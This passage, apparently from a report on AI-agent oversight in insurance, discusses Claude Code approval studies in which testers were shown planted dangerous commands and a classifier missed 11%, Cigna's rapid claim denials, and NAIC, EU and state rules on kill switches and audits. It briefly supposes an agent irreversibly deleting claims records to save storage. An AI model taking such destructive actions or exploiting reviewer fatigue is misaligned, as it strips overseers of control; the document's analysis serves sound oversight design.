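The largest body of data on people approving an agent's actions comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% of the commands were harmless. Users may reject more plans because plans are wrong more often than commands.

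Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, although testers who got through that many requests may also have been the quickest to click.

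Auto mode, a classifier that reviews commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The human testers caught only six that the classifier had let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The testers worked in an environment the researchers had set up, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an underwriter does. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic still advises people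 to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions individually and intervene more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the agent's work between starting and stopping.)

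Anthropic interprets this as a move from approval to active monitoring. That is plausible, but the study did not measure whether users interrupted at the right moments. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Programmers can also test code before they release it. Anthropic acknowledges that the same shift may be slower in fields where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it. The insurer has a further problem because nobody watches a bakery's application during the few minutes it takes to run.

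### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

A person's approval can become a formality, as it did with PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), an algorithm used by the US health insurer Cigna. PxDx compared the treatment on a doctor's bill with a list of diagnoses that justified paying for it. If they did not match, a Cigna doctor had to sign the denial. PxDx followed fixed rules and, unlike an AI agent, did not choose its own steps.

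In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending ten minutes on each claim would have taken 50,000 hours. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled.

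One patient, Nick van Terheyden, received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test that Cigna called medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. ProPublica found a company document estimating that only 5% of patients would appeal a denial, so an insurer can't treat a low number of appeals as evidence that its denials are correct.

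Cigna disputes this account. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software for speeding up payments, and denied that it was artificial intelligence or an algorithm. In computing, a fixed procedure for matching codes is ordinarily called an algorithm. On its website, Cigna adds that it automatically pays 94% of the claims in the process, and that denials through PxDx are less than 1% of all its claims. It says that the review comes after treatment, so no patient goes without care, and denies that its doctors have any incentive to reject claims. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, in the trade publication Becker's, reports the company's position that a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim and receives no more than 50 at a time.

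The 94% figure doesn't address the main criticism, which concerns how doctors reviewed the claims that Cigna denied. Software had already found the mismatch between two codes, so a doctor who only confirmed it would have added no medical judgement, even if confirming it takes only a second, as Cigna could argue.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their statement in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) accuses the company of denying thousands of claims together "without meaningful medical review". Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the judge dismissed their claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend, but let other parts of the suit proceed. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denies breaking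 the law.

On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Under the timetable both sides proposed in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request and the plaintiffs have until 15 March to reply. The California court has not yet decided whether the reviews were lawful. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

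### Does every consequential decision need a person?

Some people hold that a person should make or approve every decision with serious consequences, and some laws require this. Their best argument is that a low overall error rate doesn't help the individuals harmed by the errors. If an insurer wrongly refuses to cover a bakery, an audit that reads 1% of files will probably miss the mistake. A person can also notice facts that no rule anticipated, such as a letter mentioning that the bakery is about to move. And if the owner objects, someone who knows the case can explain the decision and change it if necessary.

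Defenders of this view can accept the evidence from Cigna and Claude Code. They would argue that it shows a problem with hurried approval, and that the remedy is to give reviewers fewer cases and more time. In van Terheyden's case, the denial was overturned after someone outside the company read the record.

Others argue that people are more useful setting limits and examining patterns. An approver who reads one file at a time can't see that a postcode has exceeded its cap or that referrals have dropped by 40%. A supervisor who corrects a badly written rule prevents every later violation it would have caused. Nominal approval can also do harm, because managers who believe a person is already checking may put off building a working gate, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

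Anthropic supports this second view. It argues that a legal requirement to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that rules should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so such a requirement would cost it money. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that human safeguards lose effectiveness in autonomous transactions, which could change how insurers price that risk.

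Much of the disagreement is about how many violations reviewers would stop and how many hours of review each one would take. Reading all 5,000 applications takes about 833 hours a day. Reviewers who caught 80% of violations would stop eight a day, at about 104 hours each. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, each violation they stopped would take over 600 hours.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) compares the time spent checking with the time lost to errors in a test of an AI reviewer. Checking a draft completely takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so full checking saves time only if the chance of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. By the same reasoning, if human reviews take ten minutes each and the violation rate is 0.2%, even perfect reviewers are worthwhile only if the average violation does harm equivalent to more than 5,000 minutes, or 83 hours, of work.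 Covering a sanctioned firm could easily do that much harm, but a late correction to a customer's letter would not.

Individual approval is therefore most justified when cases are few, mistakes are expensive, and the person makes a fresh decision instead of confirming the agent's. The insurer's large risks fit that description, and three underwriters could handle 100 of them a day. For the other 4,900 cases, the evidence gives little reason to prefer human approval of every file over good gates, a random audit and a supervisor who can change the rules. The insurer should still give a wrongly declined bakery an easy way to have a person review its case.

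### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the original documents, because a summary may omit important facts. The insurer can show the form and the broker's letter next to the agent's record, with a link from each figure to its source. For the most important figures, it can ask the reviewer to enter the value from the form before seeing the agent's value.

Reviewers' total time has to grow with the caseload. If escalations double and the number of underwriters stays the same, the time for each case falls from ten minutes to five, even without an announced change of policy. The insurer should track review times and, when the queue is full, let cases wait rather than shorten reviews.

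Reviewers also need the authority to decline a case, ask for more information or hold the file, and a contact who can stop the workflow. That authority has little effect if the insurer rewards them for speed. Cigna's scorecards counted cases handled, and ranking reviewers by that number is likely to lead to quick approvals.

The insurer can measure how often its reviewers catch violations by planting a file with a known violation among the 50 they review each day, as long as no planted file can lead to a real policy. If the reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted files in a month, their catch rate is about 80%, though it could plausibly be from 61% to 92%. If they catch only four, finding no violations in a day's 50 files rules out only violation rates above about 44%.

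## What insurance and financial supervisors require

In the United States, each state regulates insurance under its own laws. State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model documents for states to adopt but can't make law itself. An insurer that runs agents therefore faces documents with different legal force. State statutes are binding. The NAIC's model bulletin on AI is guidance on how regulators expect insurers to comply with those statutes. The NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement is a set of questions for examiners. A Connecticut plan reported in December 2026 is only a proposal.

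### Existing law and the model bulletin

Most of the binding law is older than AI agents and doesn't mention them. In a March 2026 statement quoted in Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* (2026), the NAIC said that a decision has to comply with the same state insurance laws whether a person, an algorithm or an outside vendor makes it.

The NAIC issued its model bulletin in December 2023, and a later article on Mondaq reports that roughly half the states have adopted it. The Connecticut Insurance Department's version, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), begins with the statutes, which ban unfair practices and rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The laws on rates apply however the insurer calculated them. If the pricing agent charged two similar bakeries very different premiums for no legitimate reason, the insurer could not excuse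 itself by blaming the agent.

Under the bulletin, the department expects each insurer to have a written programme for overseeing any AI that makes or supports regulated decisions. Senior managers who answer to the board should be responsible for the programme. It should cover AI systems from design to retirement, including those bought from other firms, and address monitoring, model drift, the origin of data and record-keeping. Its controls should match the risk to customers, which depends partly on how much people are involved in the final decision.

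Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence Governance For Insurers* says the NAIC bulletin "requires" a written programme. In Connecticut's softer wording, insurers are "expected" to have one, but they may use other means to show that they comply with the law if they describe those means. Connecticut does require insurers based in the state to provide an annual certification about their use of AI. An insurer without a programme has probably not broken a statute for that reason alone, but it would find it harder to convince an examiner that its decisions were lawful.

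The bulletin mainly concerns customers harmed by unlawful decisions. A bakery that gets $1.2 million of cover without an underwriter's review has not been harmed, and the $1 million threshold is the insurer's own rule. But regulators also examine whether insurers can pay their claims, so a pattern of unreviewed large risks would matter to them.

### The questions examiners may ask

The Supplement turns these expectations into questions. Regulators can use it when they examine an insurer's finances or its treatment of customers, or send it as a separate questionnaire. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the Supplement is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. Regulators do not have to use it, according to Hilton (2025) in *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*.

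Twelve states began testing it in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Each could add or change questions. The Supplement has four parts, called exhibits:

- Exhibit A asks how many AI systems and models the insurer uses in each part of its business, and how many directly affect customers or have a material financial effect.
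- Exhibit B asks how the insurer governs them, either as a narrative or as a checklist.
- Exhibit C asks for details of high-risk models, such as the version, the vendor, known limitations, the date of the last test and how the insurer monitors drift.
- Exhibit D asks what data the models use and where it comes from.

An examiner may stop after Exhibit A if the answers suggest little risk. The questions most relevant to a chain of agents are in the narrative form of Exhibit B. In version 5.0, which NAIC published for comment at the end of August 2026, one question is how the insurer assesses the "autonomy, reversibility, and reporting impact risk" of its systems. For systems that directly affect customers, the insurer should explain whether a person is in the loop, whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, how the insurer finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff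 when it introduced the system. The example insurer would have a lot to explain, since it handles 5,000 applications a day, most without human involvement, and can only partly reverse a policy after issuing it.

Much of the Supplement is organised by model, which suits a chain of agents less well. Exhibit C sorts models into those that automate a decision, those that suggest one to a person, and those that only provide information. An insurer could put the intake agent in the last group because it only reads forms, yet that agent dropped the zero that let a $1.2 million risk through. An examiner reading separate entries for the intake, pricing and binding agents would also not see that together they can issue two $600,000 policies for the same premises. The examiner would need to ask about the whole workflow as one system, which the NAIC's definition of an "AI System" seems broad enough to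 allow.

Version 5.0 also sets no acceptable error rate and has no question about how long the insurer would take to detect a change. An insurer that would need two months to notice that violations had tripled could describe its monitoring as confidently as one that would notice within a day.

Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes the more demanding guidance on human review that regulators added later. Under it, examiners should consider whether reviewers have real authority to change a decision, whether they are qualified to judge the tool, and whether the insurer can show that review works, for example with override or escalation rates.

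A low override rate doesn't prove carelessness, because at the insurer's baseline even a perfect reviewer of 1,500 random cases would find only about three violations. A high rate might mean that either the agents or the reviewers are performing badly. The files with known violations that the insurer plants among the daily reviews would be better evidence, because the insurer already knows the right answers.

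Throughout version 7.0, regulators pair their questions with requests for documents so they can check what managers tell them. They declined to adopt the formal standards of evidence that several commenters proposed, and left examiners to follow the NAIC's existing handbooks.

The working group planned to vote on version 7.0 at the NAIC's autumn meeting, held in Dallas from 14 to 17 November 2026 (Dechert, *NAIC Fall Meeting*, 2026). Legal 500's account, dated 18 November, still describes adoption as a plan. Adoption is therefore unconfirmed, and insurers should treat version 7.0 as a late draft.

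### What the industry objected to

Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups were already criticising the project heavily before the pilot began. Trade associations, vendors and consultants sent more than 20 comment letters on version 6.0, and several changes in version 7.0 gave the industry what it wanted.

The most important concerns generalized linear models (GLMs), statistical formulas that insurers have long used to set prices. Industry groups argued that regulators already oversee these through the rates insurers file with them, and that what matters is whether a model is static and transparent. Version 7.0 lets regulators leave such models out of the inquiry. Excluding a static model is reasonable when employees supply it with checked data, but less so when agents supply its inputs. If the outside scoring service used a GLM,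 the formula could be stable and still return a wrong score because an agent had sent it $120,000 instead of $1.2 million.

Regulators also removed a question about testing for "proxy relationships", where harmless-looking data stands in for a protected trait such as race. They removed a separate question about agentic AI from Exhibit C and limited Exhibit D to data used in high-risk models.

They refused some other requests. The regulator still decides whether to leave out generalized linear models (GLMs). Insurers must still answer questions about how they discover AI tools that employees use without permission, though companies complained that these questions could extend to routine office software. The definition of "Adverse Consumer Impact" includes lawful impacts, so it could cover an ordinary decision not to renew a policy.

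On that last point, the industry is right that a lawful refusal is not a fault. But an examiner can't tell which of the insurer's refusals were lawful without looking at them, so a broad definition makes sense for deciding what to examine. It would be unfair only if regulators treated every case it covered as a violation.

### The evidence AM Best described

In August 2026 the rating agency AM Best gave the NAIC's working group a more concrete list. AM Best's presenter, Edin Imsirovic, said the talk was for discussion and did not change the agency's rating criteria, methodology or guidance. An insurer therefore can't assume that meeting the items on the list would improve its rating, or that falling short would lower it.

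For agentic systems, the minutes published by NAIC record four things that Imsirovic would look for:

- tests of the agents' permissions
- logs from which the company can reconstruct what an agent did
- a kill switch that returns the process to a safe state
- a person with the authority to override the agent's actions

He added that two companies can have the same written policy but govern very differently in practice. A monitoring dashboard that never leads to a change is weak evidence of governance. An example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process is better evidence. When he asks insurers about governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop.

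The third item on the list is harder than it sounds because a kill switch can't undo policies already in force, such as the 380 the insurer issued while its sanctions search was faulty. For the insurer, a safe state would mean that the workflow issues no more policies and someone has a list of those to recheck.

Imsirovic argued that supervision should increase with the importance of the decision, the system's autonomy, the difficulty of explaining its results, the speed at which it can change, and the insurer's dependence on other firms. He did not treat agents as dangerous in themselves. An agent that makes narrow changes to existing policies needs less supervision than one that makes underwriting decisions or pays claims, which he placed in the most demanding category. Approval requirements should also depend on the action, with stricter approval for changing someone's cover than for looking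 up a record. By this reasoning, the insurer should restrict the agent that binds cover much more tightly than the one that gathers data, even if both run on the same model.

He would ask whether the insurer can detect a vendor's update to a model, test its effect, stop the system and return to a safe version. Returning to a safe version may be impossible with a rented model, because the vendor decides how long the old version remains available.

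Working group member Mary Block of Vermont compared an agent to a nonhuman employee who needs supervision, and suggested planning for its failure as a company plans for the sudden loss of a key person. Another member, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada, distinguished a chatbot that misleads a customer, which a person can correct, from an agent that irreversibly deletes the company's claims records to save storage. The deletion would not show up as a higher rate of violations, because a single violation would destroy the records. Only a gate before the action or denying the agent permission to delete records would prevent it.

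### Connecticut's proposal

*Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 4 December 2026) reports that the proposal would require the state's insurers to have mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions. This would go beyond the 2024 bulletin, whose guidelines on governance and internal controls mention monitoring and constraints on automation but no means of stopping a system. The proposal is not yet binding, and its force will depend partly on whether Connecticut adopts it as a regulation or as another statement of expectations.

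The controls an insurer needs depend on what "unauthorised" means. If it means an action outside an agent's permissions, the policy-issuing tool's signed, single-use permissions already provide the mechanism. They would not stop the policy for the bakery with the missing zero, because the binding agent had permission to issue one for $120,000. If "unauthorised" also covers actions that break the company's own rules, the insurer needs gates that check those rules against the original documents, which is much more work.

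A binding SEC rule, enforced in the Knight Capital case, already requires stockbrokers with market access to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits before they reach an exchange. It applies to automated orders whether conventional software or an AI agent produces them. The rule is easier to comply with than a general duty to halt unauthorised actions would be, because a dollar limit leaves little to interpret.

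### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, but the EU has postponed the Act's duties for the relevant high-risk uses until 2 December 2027. In finance, these uses are assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The bakery's commercial property insurance is not one of these uses, but the duties would apply if the insurer used the same chain of agents to sell life insurance.

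The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. The provider must build the system to record events automatically. People must be able to oversee it, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. After release, the provider must keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance, including, where relevant, its interactions with other AI systems. The requirement to analyse interactions is one of the few anywhere that deal directly with chains of AI systems.

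The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A regulated financial firm can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial services law already requires.

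Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short for insurance, where a family might dispute a life insurance decision years later, so an insurer would have reason to keep them longer. Financial firms keep these logs as part of their records under financial services law, which may also require a longer period.

The Act is concerned with harm to people, so the duty to suspend would not apply merely because the chain broke the company's own threshold for underwriter review. It probably would apply if a pricing agent began to charge disabled applicants more without justification.

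In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority published an opinion on how existing insurance law applies to insurers' uses of AI that fall outside the high-risk list. AM Best described the authority's approach as risk-based and proportionate, like the NAIC's. The opinion would be the more relevant guide for an insurer covering European bakeries.

### What the example insurer could show

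The table lists evidence that the insurer could prepare. The AI Act's duties would apply only if the insurer used the workflow for life or health insurance in the EU. AM Best's list is not a requirement.

| Subject | Where it comes up | What the insurer could show |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Supplement | Each agent's permissions, and the share of cases that no person sees before binding |
| Reversibility | Supplement, AM Best | The compensating action for each step, and what it can't undo |
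| Reconstruction | AI Act, AM Best | The trace of one application, with the versions of the models, prompts and policy |
| Human review | Supplement, AI Act, AM Best | Cases that reviewers changed, time spent per case, and results on planted files |
| Stopping | AI Act, AM Best, Connecticut's proposal | A practice stop, with the number of policies issued after the order |
| Changes by vendors | Supplement, AM Best | The outcomes of stored applications before and after an update |

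Most of this comes from records and tests that the insurer needs anyway. The practice stop is most likely to be missing, since it interrupts business and may reveal that the kill switch doesn't work. Because it can reveal such a failure, an examiner would learn more from it than from a written description of the switch.

### Who answers for a vendor's score

Suppose the outside scoring service updates its model, and the new version confuses two neighbouring districts. Forty bakeries a day that should score 0.31 now score 0.62, so the pricing agent charges them more. The insurer has changed nothing, and all of its agents work as intended.

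The insurer still answers to the regulator and the bakeries for those premiums. Connecticut's bulletin makes the insurer responsible for ensuring that rates developed with AI comply with the law. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026) describes the same principle as a theme of the NAIC's August meeting. Depending on their contract, the insurer may be able to recover money from the vendor, but it still has a duty to the customers.

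The trace helps establish whether the vendor is at fault. If the insurer sent the wrong district, the vendor's service correctly scored the record it received. If the record was right and the score changed when the vendor's version number changed, the insurer has a strong claim against the vendor. Without version numbers, the insurer would have to infer the cause from the dates.

According to Mondaq's summary of its bulletin, the NAIC expects insurers to investigate vendors before using their systems, and to seek contracts with audit rights and a duty to cooperate with regulators. Version 7.0 of the Supplement adds questions about how the insurer obtains enough evidence to monitor a vendor's model and how it learns of material changes or incidents. Even vendors that never deal with a regulator will probably receive these questions, because insurers will pass them on.

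A small insurer may not be able to get such terms. Imsirovic acknowledges that testing rights and notice of updates can be much harder to obtain than internal controls. Without them, the insurer could send the service a fixed set of old applications every morning and compare the scores with the previous day's. If the set included bakeries in both districts, the insurer would discover the fault on Monday or Tuesday, without the vendor's help. It would still need another way to price bakeries while the vendor fixed the problem, which is why Imsirovic also asks how difficult a tool would be to replace.

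If many insurers use the same service, bakeries across the two districts may find that every quote has gone up. Each insurer would see only its own customers, so none could tell how far the problem extended. The NAIC is developing a framework for overseeing vendors of data and models, which may lead to a model law in 2026 or 2027, according to Mondaq. States would have to adopt that law before it bound anyone.

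Colorado has proposed rules that cover longer chains of suppliers, under a state law on automated decisions about consumers. A "midstream" developer is one that builds on another firm's system and supplies the result to others. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Proposes Detailed Rules Implementing New ADMT And Chatbot Laws* (2026), it would have to collect documentation from the firms above it and pass it down the chain. Developers would also have to tell users about known risks, limitations, testing and ways to monitor the output. Once final, the rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The law protects consumers, so it may not help a bakery that buys commercial insurance.

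The EU's AI Act gives suppliers some direct duties, but selling a component doesn't make a vendor responsible for the whole workflow. An insurer that built a life insurance workflow from its own agents and an outside scoring service, then put it into use under its own name, would probably be both the provider and the deployer of that workflow. The scoring firm would have to agree in writing to give the insurer the information and technical access it needs to comply. The insurer would remain responsible for how the parts work together, including violations that occur when every component worked correctly.
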